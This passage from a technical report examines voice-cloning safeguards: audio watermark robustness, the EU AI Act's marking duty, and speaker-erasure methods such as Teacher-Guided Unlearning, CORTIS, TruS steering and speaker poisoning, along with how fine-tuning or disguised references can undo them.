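Most of these figures come from teams comparing their own watermark with older ones, and the scores depend heavily on the test. WavMark, another audio-level watermark, scored 1.00 after MP3 compression in Ren and colleagues' test and 0.74 in Liu and colleagues'. AudioSeal scored 0.50 after Ren and colleagues' low-pass filter and 0.98 after Liu and colleagues'. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* is a useful outside check because it uses AudioSeal to study a different question. Its experiments applied watermarks repeatedly to help them survive MusicGen's tokenizer, which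 fits AudioSeal's poor results with codecs. An independent benchmark would need to set a standard strength for each distortion and include reconstruction by models that the watermark's developers had not chosen.

### The marking duty in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output, in a machine-readable format, as artificially generated or manipulated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed some of its deadlines. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 must comply with the marking requirement by 2 December 2026, and newer systems have had to comply since 2 August.

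*AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, describes the Article 50 duties as applying immediately to all systems, whenever they came onto the market. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that machine-readable marking has its own transition period and that the amendment did not postpone the other Article 50 duties. FEDIL gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

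The European Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking. A yes/no watermark could provide the disclosure that Article 50(2) requires without identifying the customer. The marking duty doesn't depend on whether the speaker agreed, so a service could correctly mark a clip as synthetic even though it had cloned the voice without permission.

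## Retraining VoiceBox to forget ten speakers

Weight-level erasure is meant to stop a model from producing unauthorised voice clones. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim and colleagues presented what they describe as the first such method for zero-shot voice cloning. They tested it on VoiceBox, a Meta speech model, with ten speakers to forget.

Meta did not release VoiceBox, so the team trained its own copy on LibriHeavy, about 50,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by roughly 7,000 readers. They picked ten readers at random from those with a middling amount of audio, and had about 20 minutes from each. They used five minutes of each person's audio for testing and the rest for retraining. The retained voices in the tests came from LibriSpeech, whose test speakers don't appear in LibriHeavy, so the model had not been trained on them.

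### Deleting the recordings barely changed the clones

The most literal way to honour a removal request under the General Data Protection Regulation is to delete the person's recordings and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Researchers in machine unlearning, which studies how to remove data or abilities from trained models, call this exact unlearning. It has long been the field's gold standard because the new model can't have learned anything from recordings it was never trained on.

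The VoiceBox model trained without the ten speakers copied their voices almost as well as the original did. Given three seconds of a protected voice, the original model produced speech with an average speaker similarity of 0.708, compared with 0.687 for the new model. Training the original further on everybody else's recordings lowered its score only to 0.675.

For comparison, the team scored pairs of real recordings with the same verification model. Two recordings of one person averaged 0.66, and recordings of two different people averaged 0.09. By that measure, the retrained model's clones were as similar to the ten speakers as real recordings of one person usually are to each other.

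The ten speakers' own recordings had therefore added only about 0.02 to the similarity. The model takes the voice from the reference recording supplied with each request, so there is no stored copy to delete. *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* also calls conventional unlearning insufficient for these models, for the same reason.

### How Teacher-Guided Unlearning works

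During training, VoiceBox learns to restore a hidden part of a clip's mel-spectrogram from the text and the remaining audio. It clones a voice the same way, with the reference recording as the remaining audio and speech for the new sentence as the hidden part.

The model fills the gap by flow matching. In training, the software blends random noise $x_0$ with the real speech $x_1$ (leaving out a very small constant):

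$$w = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished speech). The network takes $w$ as input and predicts the direction from the noise to the speech, $x_1 - x_0$. If a spectrogram had only one value, with noise of 2 and real speech of 10, the correct prediction would be 8.

For a protected speaker, the gap should be filled in somebody else's voice. The obvious training example would be a recording of another person saying the same words with exactly the same timing, frame by frame, and such recordings don't naturally exist. Kim and colleagues' main method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, uses the original model to make them:

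1. The software takes a clip of a protected speaker, with its transcript, and hides part of the audio.
2. The original model, called the teacher, speaks the text without any reference recording. Its voice then depends on the random noise it starts from, so it varies from one clip to the next.
3. The model being retrained, called the student, starts as a copy of the teacher. It receives the same text together with the protected speaker's audio.
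4. Training pushes the student to fill the gap with the teacher's speech instead of the protected speaker's.

In the one-value example, suppose the teacher's speech has a value of 6. The student's target is now 6 − 2 = 4, even though the input still includes audio from the speaker whose value was 10. Over many clips, the student learns to ignore the information about the voice in a protected reference.

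On everyone else's clips, the student goes on training exactly as VoiceBox did originally. The total loss combines the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{retained} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{protected}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

As written, the formula gives the protected speakers four times the weight of the retained ones, but the team drew protected clips only 20% of the time. If both settings applied, they cancelled out, and the two tasks had equal influence across the whole run.

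Retraining the model to forget ten speakers took 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original. Similarity to the protected speakers dropped sharply within the first tenth of the run. Similarity to the retained speakers also fell at first, then recovered over the rest of the run, so most of the computing went into restoring it.

### Methods that damaged the model

The team also tried two standard unlearning methods and a cheaper version of its own. The table compares all of them:

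| Method | Similarity, protected | Similarity, retained | Word error rate, protected | Word error rate, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Divergence maximisation | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
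| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Gradient reversal runs training backwards on the protected speakers' clips, so each step increases the model's error on them. That error has no upper limit, and garbling the words or distorting the sound raises it just as well as changing the voice. The team searched for a learning rate that would keep the error under control and settled on a tiny one, but the model still became much worse at copying everybody's voice.

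Divergence maximisation compares the new model with the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training keeps the divergence small for retained speakers and makes it as large as possible for protected ones, again without a limit. Similarity was low, at 0.179, but the word error rate was 47.2%, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to return noise for protected speakers. They attribute this to the way the model mixes information about the voice with information about the words, which makes it hard to remove the voice without damaging the words.

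Both methods penalise the model for its old output without showing it a new one. Sample-Guided Unlearning supplies a new output and needs no teacher. It joins a protected speaker's clip to a retained speaker's clip, hides the whole second clip, and trains the model to restore it. The model learns to follow a protected voice with a different one. However, VoiceBox normally has audio on both sides of a gap, and here it has audio only before the gap. Hiding just the middle of the joined clip would not help, because the two speakers differ in tempo and rhythm and the model might learn to jump unnaturally between them.

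This less resource-intensive method protected the ten speakers nearly as well, but similarity for retained voices fell by about a fifth. Retained similarity dropped as the number of protected speakers grew, from 0.586 with one to 0.566 with three and 0.523 with ten.

### Results of the teacher-guided version

Teacher-Guided Unlearning cut similarity for protected voices to 0.169. Half of the real pairs of different speakers scored between 0.02 and 0.17, so the new voices resembled the reference about as much as a stranger's would, though near the top of that range. Similarity for retained voices fell by 2.8%, from 0.649 to 0.631. The model's speech was still clear for both groups. The transcriber got 2.4% of the words wrong in sentences generated for the protected speakers, compared with 2.5% in real recordings of them.

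Ratings from 25 listeners agreed with the automatic scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the similarity between a protected speaker's reference recording and the model's output at 4.44 before retraining and 1.28 after. For retained speakers, the rating rose slightly, from 4.47 to 4.67.

Listeners gave even genuine recordings of the same people only 3.89 and 3.70, because they were told to consider speaking style, room acoustics and background noise along with the voice. A clone picks up the style, acoustics and noise of its reference recording, which another real recording may not share. Part of the fall to 1.28 could therefore come from changes in these qualities, but a fall that large almost certainly involves the voice as well.

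The listeners also compared the retrained model's sound quality with the original's, on a scale from −3 to 3. Quality was practically unchanged for retained speakers (−0.02) and slightly worse for protected speakers (−0.45), though the protected speakers have little reason to mind. In a separate test, which involved replacing noisy stretches of speech, the retrained model matched the speaker slightly less well than the original (0.641 against 0.666).

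Similarity for retained speakers was 0.624 with one protected speaker, 0.626 with three and 0.631 with ten, but the ten-speaker model was trained for 145,000 steps and the others for only 10,000. Retained similarity recovers as training goes on, so the longer training may have hidden a loss in quality. When the team erased ten speakers in 10,000 steps from a VoiceBox trained on a different collection, LibriTTS, retained similarity fell from 0.610 to 0.548, or about 10%. Erasing more speakers may well take more computing to get the same quality.

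### Are the substitute voices random?

If the model replaced every protected voice in the same way, a user might be able to reverse the change and recover the original. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that only changes the pitch, which the user could change back. They therefore wanted the substitute voice to be random, and devised a score for this randomness called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF). *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) later reused the score for a method that steers the model while it generates speech.

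For each test sentence, the original model speaks the text without a reference and the new model speaks it with one. A verification model computes an embedding for each clip, and a function called softmax turns each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. The score then compares these two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad \text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}_i$$

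The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the new model's voices are as random as those the original model makes up.

On protected speakers, Teacher-Guided Unlearning scored 0.871, the sample-guided version 0.866 and divergence maximisation 0.810. The original model, which copied these speakers faithfully and with no randomness, scored 0.846. These scores are hard to interpret because the best erasure method scored only 0.025 higher than the model that had erased nothing.

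A deeper flaw is that the score never compares the new model's outputs with one another. Suppose only two voices exist, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the original model picks one at random. A new model that also picks at random will match the original's choice half the time, with a divergence of 0, and differ half the time, with a divergence of 0.368, so it scores 0.816. A model that always uses the same bland voice, (0.5, 0.5), has a divergence of 0.102 every time. It scores 0.898, so it is rated as more random than the model that picks at random.

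(This assumes that the two clips start from unrelated noise. If both models start from the same noise, a good student might reproduce the teacher's voice each time and score higher.)

A simpler test would be to generate several clips from one protected reference and measure how similar they are to each other. Kim and colleagues plotted the outputs for eight protected speakers, and these mixed together instead of clustering by speaker, which is consistent with random voices. The teacher's voices also varied by design, so the substitutes probably vary too, but spk-ZRF is poor evidence for it.

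### A stranger, some sound-alikes and the guidance setting

A person who wants protection may never have been in the training data. The team tested this case with a LibriTTS speaker who was not in VoiceBox's training data. The original model copied this speaker with a similarity of 0.678, and Teacher-Guided Unlearning reduced that to 0.186. Similarity for the retained voices stayed at 0.630. Erasure can thus cover anybody who supplies enough recordings. But to protect their privacy this way, the person has to give perhaps 15 minutes of speech to a company they want nothing to do with.

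Erasing one person's voice can also affect people who sound similar. To test this, the team picked out retained recordings that scored above 0.40 for similarity against at least one recording of a protected speaker, which is much closer than two strangers usually are. The original model copied these voices with a similarity of 0.637, compared with 0.622 for the teacher-guided model and 0.411 for the sample-guided model. The sample-guided method therefore made the model much worse at copying people who only sounded like a protected speaker.

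The team also checked whether the model copied retained speakers less well the more they resembled a protected one. They found a weak correlation of 0.14 in the opposite direction.

The results are encouraging, but averages can hide a few complete failures. If about 3% of the sound-alikes got a stranger's voice and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall by about as much as it did. Some people, such as siblings, could also sound much more alike than the 0.40 threshold requires. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could take a useful tool away from others with similar voices.

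The amount of protection also depends on a setting that anyone running the model can change. VoiceBox makes two predictions at each step, one using the text and the reference and one using neither, then combines them:

$$\hat v = (1+\alpha)\,v_{\text{with text and reference}} - \alpha\,v_{\text{with neither}}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the output moves away from the prediction that ignores the request. The team used 0.7 in its main tests and tried three other values:

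| Guidance setting $\alpha$ | Similarity, protected | Similarity, retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.265 | 0.552 |
| 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.583 |
| 0.7 | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.629 |

Switching guidance off raised similarity for protected voices by more than half, to 0.265, which the team attributes to greater reliance on the reference audio. That score still indicates a poor imitation. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports scores for 200 pairs of real recordings. Different-speaker scores ranged up to 0.32, and same-speaker scores started at 0.46. The table suggests that some information about the voice still gets through, but changing this one setting isn't enough to recover the voice.

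### Training the voices back in

Somebody who has the weights can do more than change a setting. To test this, Kim and colleagues took the erased model and trained it further on recordings of all ten protected speakers:

| Model | Audio per speaker | Extra steps | Similarity, protected | Similarity, retained | Word error rate, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
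| After erasure | – | – | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% |
| Trained further | 15 minutes | 36,250 | 0.735 | 0.303 | 4.2% |
| Trained further | 1 minute | 14,500 | 0.162 | 0.226 | 4.6% |

With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, an attacker could make the model imitate the protected voices slightly better than it had originally. Kim and colleagues do not count this as recovery, because the model could no longer copy anyone else properly. In their view, the attacker had only built an ordinary text-to-speech system for those ten people, and could have done that with another model. With one minute of audio, the model did not regain the protected voices at all. The team concludes that a phone scammer with a short sample could neither restore the model nor clone the person's voice.

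The attacker didn't get the original model back, as they say, but an impersonator only needs one voice. A similarity of 0.735 is enough for that, and damage to the other voices doesn't matter because the impersonator still has the undamaged download. Their remark about other models is also fair, but it is a reason to think that erasure offers little protection against someone with 15 minutes of audio. Many teachers, podcasters and politicians have published far more than that.

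The one-minute result is more encouraging for people with only a short clip online, but it depends on a single training recipe. The team did not try that recipe on the original VoiceBox. If one minute per speaker had also failed there, the failure would have had nothing to do with erasure. There is some reason to suspect the recipe, since few-shot speaker adaptation can work with that little speech. The recipe also seems to have badly damaged the model's general ability to follow a reference, as retained similarity fell to 0.226.

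A more careful attacker could mix in recordings of other people to preserve that ability, freeze most of the weights and train a small adapter, or target one victim instead of ten, so one failed attempt doesn't show that a voice is irrecoverable. The two runs also differed in both length and amount of audio, so the apparent safety of one-minute samples can't be attributed to the audio alone.

### How a second removal undid the first

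A recipe that needs no recordings of the protected person for training turned up in the 2026 follow-up, where nobody was trying to attack the model. Kim, Kang and colleagues asked what happens when removal requests arrive one at a time, as they would in real life. They erased one speaker from VoiceBox with Teacher-Guided Unlearning, discarded the recordings, and then erased the next:

| Stage | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | Speaker 3 | Retained voices |
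|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| After erasing speaker 1 | 0.164 | – | – | 0.624 |
| After erasing speaker 2 | 0.612 | 0.198 | – | 0.563 |
| After erasing speaker 3 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |

Erasing the second speaker raised similarity for speaker 1 from 0.164 to 0.612. This was 85% of its original value, compared with 87% for retained voices, so the model could again copy speaker 1 about as well as it copied anybody.

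Kim, Kang and colleagues call this catastrophic re-learning and trace it to the part of the loss that preserves retained voices, which trains the model to copy whatever reference it receives. Once the training no longer includes speaker 1 as an exception, the model's general ability to copy voices extends to speaker 1 again.

This makes the one-minute result in the earlier recovery test look much less reassuring. An attacker might be able to train an erased model on freely available recordings of other people, then give it three seconds of the protected voice as a reference. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test that attack, and they list fine-tuning attacks among their open questions. Their training differed slightly from what an attacker would do because it also erased another speaker, but about four-fifths of the clips were ordinary clips from retained speakers.

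A provider could avoid the problem by erasing everyone on the list again each time a name is added. Training would take longer with every request, rising from 29 hours for a single speaker to 87.5 hours by the third on two high-end graphics processors. The provider would also have to keep the recordings of everyone who had asked to be forgotten, which Kim, Kang and colleagues call the data retention paradox.

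Their own solution, CORTIS, limits each new erasure in two ways. It first ranks the model's weights with a quantity called Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a loss responds to each weight:

$$\text{saliency} = \frac{F_{\text{new speaker}}+\epsilon}{\max(F_{\text{retained}},\,F_{\text{earlier speakers}})+\epsilon}$$

A weight ranks high if it matters for forgetting the new speaker and matters little for retained voices or for speakers erased earlier ($\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero). Only the top 30% of weights may change. After every step, CORTIS also removes the part of the change that lies along directions it used for earlier erasures. P2Mark uses the same kind of projection to stop speech training from harming its watermark.

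After five requests, all five speakers scored below 0.18. Without the projection, the first two speakers' scores had risen back to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request. Each later request took 3.5 hours. However, forgetting the five speakers, whose voices were quite distinct, reduced retained similarity by about 19%, to 0.527.

CORTIS reduces the data retention paradox but does not remove it. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it keeps a separate checkpoint for each erased speaker, which reveals how the model changed for that person. But CORTIS needs the Fisher information for each earlier speaker and a summary of the training directions, and it calculates both from the speaker's recordings. These are much less revealing than audio, but they are still data about someone who asked to be removed. The projection also restrains only the provider, because an attacker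 who trains the model further will not apply it.

### Erasure or a built-in recogniser?

Kim and colleagues say the retrained model has lost its knowledge of the protected voices. It may instead have learned to recognise the ten speakers' voices and respond to them differently.

The training fits this second description well. The model is trained to produce a random voice when the reference comes from a protected speaker and to copy the voice otherwise, so it has to distinguish the two cases from the audio. Kim and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss their test of sound-alikes, where they expect the model to "clearly classify forget speakers and remain speakers".

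The result for the speaker from outside the training data is harder to explain as erasure. VoiceBox had not been trained on any recordings of this person, so the retraining must have added something, presumably a way to tell that person's voice from others.

The good results for sound-alikes are fair to those speakers, but they are also evidence against erasure. Suppose Anna is protected and Ben sounds very much like her. If the model can still copy Ben accurately, it can still produce voices close to Anna's. This suggests that the model keeps the ability to make Anna's voice and that the retraining only stops it from copying her voice from her recordings.

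The return of speaker 1 in the follow-up is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Further training seems to have removed an exception and exposed an ability the model had all along. But a model that had really lost the ability might also have rebuilt it from similar voices.

One could reply that the distinction hardly applies to this kind of model, because VoiceBox never stored Anna's voice. Its ability to copy her was just the way it responded to her recordings. Teacher-Guided Unlearning changes that response by changing the model's weights, which a blocklist leaves as they were.

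The distinction does matter for evasion, because a recogniser protects Anna only when it recognises her. Kim and colleagues retrained the model on audiobook readings and tested it on other readings by the same people. They did not test whether it would recognise a protected speaker who was shouting, had a cold or was talking on a bad phone line. A user could also disguise the reference, for instance by raising its pitch, and then lower the pitch of the result. The random substitute voices guard against a user who alters the output, but they won't appear if the model does not recognise the altered reference.

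If the weights contain a recogniser, they also contain something that works like Anna's blocklist entry, though nobody can simply read it out. Anyone who has both the original and the retrained model can check whether Anna is protected by giving each a clip of her voice and listening for whether the retrained one produces speech in someone else's voice.

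## Steering a speaker's identity away during generation: the TruS method

Retraining a model to forget a voice takes many hours, and the follow-up to the VoiceBox study showed that a second removal can undo the first. Lee, Shin and Lee avoid both problems with TruS, a method they released in January 2026 and tested on F5-TTS, an open cloning model. TruS doesn't change the model's weights. Instead, it alters the model's activations while the model generates speech from a protected person's recording, so that the output sounds less like that person.

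### Directions in a model's activations

TruS is a form of activation steering, a technique that researchers have also used to make language models' answers less toxic. Activation steering assumes that a broad quality such as toxicity corresponds roughly to one direction in a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes. To find this direction, engineers average the activations for examples with the quality, then subtract the average for examples without it. Adding the resulting steering vector to the activations strengthens the quality, and subtracting it weakens the quality.

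Steering works in speech models too. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) describes adding a sadness vector in five layers of F5-TTS while the model copied a neutral recording, which made the output much more likely to register as sad. In *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, Yang and Hansen (2026) used steering to reduce Chinese accents in English speech from Qwen3-TTS. Steering just one of the larger model's 28 layers reduced the share of its clips that an accent classifier labelled as Chinese-accented from 84% to 9%.

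TruS is meant to remove the voice and keep everything else, including the emotion and the rhythm, whereas Yang and Hansen wanted to change the accent without losing the voice.

### How TruS finds and removes an identity

Like VoiceBox, F5-TTS refines random noise into speech over a series of steps. At each step, the unfinished speech passes through 22 layers (Chen, Niu and colleagues, *F5-TTS*, 2024). A 32-step run would therefore have 704 combinations of layer and step at which to steer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early steps form the outline of the speech and the later ones add fine detail, so the voice may be easier to remove at some steps than at others.

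TruS first needs an average speaker for comparison. The software runs recordings of about 30 retained speakers through the model and averages their activations at each layer and step. It then subtracts this average from the protected speaker's activations at the same place:

$$d = a_{\text{protected}} - a_{\text{average}}$$

The result, $d$, is the identity direction. Where the two sets of activations differ most, TruS takes the model's current activation $h$ and removes the part of it that lies along $d$:

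$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

This is P2Mark's projection, applied to activations instead of gradients.

In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers. The average speaker's activation is (1, −1) and Anna's is (4, 3), so $d$ is (3, 4). For Anna, $h \cdot d$ is 24 and $d \cdot d$ is 25, so TruS subtracts 24/25, or 0.96, times (3, 4). This leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is close to the average speaker's activation.

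Now suppose Anna is angry, and anger adds (4, −3) to her activation, at right angles to $d$. Her activation becomes (8, 0), and TruS changes it to (5.12, −3.84), which still includes the full (4, −3) from her anger. If anger had instead added (5, 0), which lies partly along $d$, only (3.2, −2.4) of it would have remained. TruS can therefore preserve emotion only to the extent that the model represents emotion and identity in separate directions.

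TruS steers only where the difference is more than one standard deviation above the average difference. If the differences at five places were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average would be 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so TruS would steer only at the last place. Lower thresholds, which select more places, removed less of the voice. Lee, Shin and Lee conclude that the strict threshold picks out the activations that carry identity and avoids disturbing the pronunciation.

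The team also tried averaging 10, 30 or 50 retained speakers and settled on 30, which gave the lowest similarity and the fewest word errors for speakers in the model's training data. Averaging 50 worked best for other speakers but did worse on the first group.

### Results without training

TruS reduced speaker similarity by 0.180 both for protected speakers whose recordings were in the training data (from 0.657 to 0.477) and for speakers the model had never been trained on (from 0.668 to 0.488). This makes sense because TruS calculates the identity direction from activations, which the model produces for any speaker's recording.

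For the unseen speakers, the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%, or about one more wrong word in every 80. The speech is still easy to understand. Lee, Shin and Lee also report that it kept the emotion of the reference recording.

TruS requires no training. The provider has to compute the average speaker once and do a little extra processing for each protected request, but it can protect another speaker without changing the model's weights. Adding that speaker therefore can't bring back a voice that was already protected. The provider can also lift a person's protection immediately if that person changes their mind.

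### Is a similarity of 0.48 low enough?

Kim and colleagues also scored pairs of real recordings, which averaged 0.66 for the same person and 0.09 for strangers. Half of the same-speaker pairs fell between 0.57 and 0.76. If the TruS scores were on the same scale, 0.48 would be low for two recordings of one person but far above the usual score for strangers. Steering would have lowered the original clones' score about a third of the way to the strangers' average, compared with 87% of the way for Teacher-Guided Unlearning on VoiceBox.

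The scales may well differ, though. Kim and colleagues measured similarity with a verification model based on WavLM, while the TruS scores seem to come from another model, ECAPA-TDNN. Yang and Hansen used ECAPA-TDNN as one of their measures, and also counted how often it accepted a clip as the reference speaker. They set the threshold at the equal error rate on real speech:

| Qwen3-TTS version | Accent steering | Average similarity | Clips accepted as the reference speaker |
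|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Off | 0.69 | 99.3% |
| 0.6B | On | 0.41 | 65.0% |
| 1.7B | Off | 0.70 | 99.1% |
| 1.7B | On | 0.52 | 88.1% |

The TruS averages fall between the two steered results. If acceptance followed the same pattern, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the steered clips would still pass as the protected person. This is only a rough estimate, because the speech models and speakers are different and acceptance depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average.

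Similarity for the larger Qwen model fell by 0.18, as much as with TruS, even though Yang and Hansen were trying to preserve the voice. In their listening test, 13 people still rated the steered speech above 4.1 out of 5 for resemblance to the reference speaker's voice. Yang and Hansen estimate that about a quarter of the drop in similarity came from the change of accent. Verification scores depend on accent as well as voice, so a lower score doesn't always mean a listener would hear a different person.

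TruS directly targets identity, so a fall of 0.18 may make a bigger audible difference there. Even so, it would be unwise to promise someone, based on an average of 0.48, that their family won't recognise the clone. A fraudster can also generate many clips and use the most convincing one.

TruS weakens the protected voice, whereas Teacher-Guided Unlearning replaces it with a random one. A user might be able to strengthen the protected voice again by editing the audio TruS produces.

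### The retraining methods on F5-TTS

For comparison, Lee, Shin and Lee re-implemented Kim and colleagues' two retraining methods, the teacher-guided one and the sample-guided one, on F5-TTS. The results were very uneven:

| Version of F5-TTS | Training hours | Similarity, protected voices |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, longer run | 430 | 0.510 |
| Retrained, shorter run | 48 | 0.106 |
| TruS, speakers in the training data | 0 | 0.477 |
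| TruS, other speakers | 0 | 0.488 |

The longer run supports using TruS, which did slightly better without any training. But the shorter run, which took two days, reduced similarity to less than a quarter of what TruS left. A provider that cares mainly about protection might find those two days worthwhile, provided that the model still copied other voices well.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the original study. In that study, both methods brought similarity below 0.2 on VoiceBox, with scores only 0.025 apart. When Kim and colleagues repeated the teacher-guided method on a VoiceBox trained with a different speech dataset, similarity for protected voices fell from 0.503 to 0.184 in 10,000 steps. On F5-TTS, one method brought similarity below both original scores, while the other barely reduced it.

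The difference may come from the models. VoiceBox receives labels for the speech sound in each short slice of audio, which specify when each sound occurs. Kim and colleagues relied on this timing when they built their training examples. F5-TTS receives only the letters of the text, padded to the length of the audio, and has to infer the timing. Applying the retraining methods to F5-TTS therefore requires adapting them, and poorly chosen settings could easily explain a score of 0.510. The verification models probably differed too, but that can't explain a gap of 0.404 between two versions of F5-TTS in the same comparison.

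Chen and colleagues trained F5-TTS from scratch in a little over a week on eight graphics processors, or at least 1,344 processor-hours. If the 430 hours of retraining were on a single processor, retraining used about a third of that. If they were on eight processors running together, retraining took longer than the original training, which would make little sense for removing a few voices.

Lee, Shin and Lee also claim that retraining methods can protect only speakers from the model's training data. Kim and colleagues' test on a speaker from outside the training data contradicts this. Both of their retraining methods worked, and the sample-guided one reduced similarity to 0.157, slightly lower than the teacher-guided one. The test covered only one person, but Lertpetchpun and colleagues later retrained another model to suppress up to 15 unseen speakers and found them easier to suppress than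 speakers from the training data.

A weaker version of the claim is true. TruS can start covering a new person as soon as the provider has a recording of them, whereas retraining covers them only after another round of training.

### Why TruS needs a registry

The subtraction that gives Anna's identity direction works equally well for any customer, so if the provider applied TruS to every request, nobody would get a good clone of their own voice. The provider therefore needs a registry of protected people and a way to recognise them in reference recordings, in practice speaker verification with a threshold.

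This brings back most of the problems of a blocklist, including the need to store voice data. If the verification model misses a disguised or noisy recording of Anna, TruS doesn't run and the user gets an ordinary clone. If it mistakes a customer for Anna, the customer gets a clone that sounds less like them, perhaps with no explanation, whereas with a refusal they would at least know that something had gone wrong.

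A provider that has recognised Anna's voice could also refuse the request, which would protect her completely in that instance, while TruS would return speech with a similarity of about 0.48. Steering makes more sense when the user has a legitimate reason to keep the performance without the voice. For example, a documentary maker might want to translate an anonymous witness's testimony and preserve its emotion, but the remaining resemblance could endanger the witness.

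The provider could skip recognizing the speaker and instead remove every registered person's direction from every request. But other people's voices lie partly along those directions, so each person added to the register would probably make everyone's clones slightly worse.

Like a blocklist, TruS offers no protection once somebody has the model. Chen and colleagues published the code and trained weights of F5-TTS, so a user who downloads them and runs the model without TruS can clone Anna's voice as well as before.

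A publisher could try to build the projection into the weights, since removing a fixed direction from a layer's output is equivalent to changing the weights that produce it. But the altered model would remove that direction from every voice it copied. To leave other voices unchanged, it would need some way to distinguish Anna's recordings from other people's, which retraining seems to have given VoiceBox.

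## Filtering and weight editing tested side by side for 1, 15 and 100 voices

Tests of blocklists, TruS and Teacher-Guided Unlearning used different speech models and verification models, so their results can't be used to tell which method protects people better. Lertpetchpun and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, tested filters and weight-level erasure on the same model with the same recordings. They call weight-level erasure "speaker poisoning", and first released the study as *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* before expanding it under its present title.

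The team used StyleTTS2, an open voice-cloning model. Its style encoder turns a recording into a style vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice and manner of speaking. A diffusion module, guided by the reference recording, generates the style vector for the new sentence, and a decoder turns the text and the vector into sound. The team retrained only the diffusion module, for 60,000 steps, so that the voice would change but the pronunciation would not.

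The team picked 1, 15 or 100 protected speakers at random from the audiobook readers in the model's training data. Everybody else counted as retained. The team held out a tenth of each person's recordings for testing.

### Two filters and two ways to retrain

The real filter uses Microsoft's WavLM verification model to compare each reference recording with recordings of the protected speakers. If the similarity exceeds 0.86, the threshold in Microsoft's example code, the filter swaps the reference for a retained speaker's recording, redrawing until one scores below 0.86. The perfect filter makes the same swap, but the team supplied it with a list of which references came from protected speakers. No provider could build the perfect filter, but it shows how well filtering would work if recognition never failed.

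The first retraining method, Teacher-Guided Poisoning, adapts Kim and colleagues' method for VoiceBox. The original model, acting as the teacher, receives a sentence and a recording of a random retained speaker. The student learns to match the teacher's output, but in half of the training examples it receives a protected speaker's recording instead of the one the teacher received. It should therefore learn to produce a retained speaker's voice when given a recording of a protected speaker.

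Encoder-Guided Poisoning, the team's own method, works the same way, except that the student learns to match the style vector that the style encoder computes from the retained speaker's real recording. The team reasoned that a student learns little from a teacher no larger than itself and mostly picks up the teacher's errors.

Neither method explicitly penalises an output that still resembles the protected speaker. To add such a penalty, the team used a triplet loss, which compares three style vectors:

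$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(\|x-a\|^2 - \|x-n\|^2 + \beta,\; 0\big), \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

Here $x$ is the student's output, $a$ is the vector of the retained speaker it should match, and $n$ is the vector of a protected speaker. Suppose the squared distance from $x$ to $a$ is 0.2 and from $x$ to $n$ is 0.4. The loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1, so training pushes $x$ closer to $a$ and further from $n$. If the squared distance to $a$ stays at 0.2, the loss reaches zero and training stops pushing once the squared distance to $n$ reaches 0.5. The team applied this loss only to the examples with a protected reference.

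### Scoring how well the two groups separate

Average similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the verification model's scale, and it hides how much two groups overlap. Lertpetchpun and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), named after a graph of the error rates at every possible threshold. It has a simpler meaning. Pick one clip that the model generated from a retained speaker's recording and one that it generated from a protected speaker's. The AUC is the probability that the retained clip is more similar to its own reference than the protected clip is to its own:

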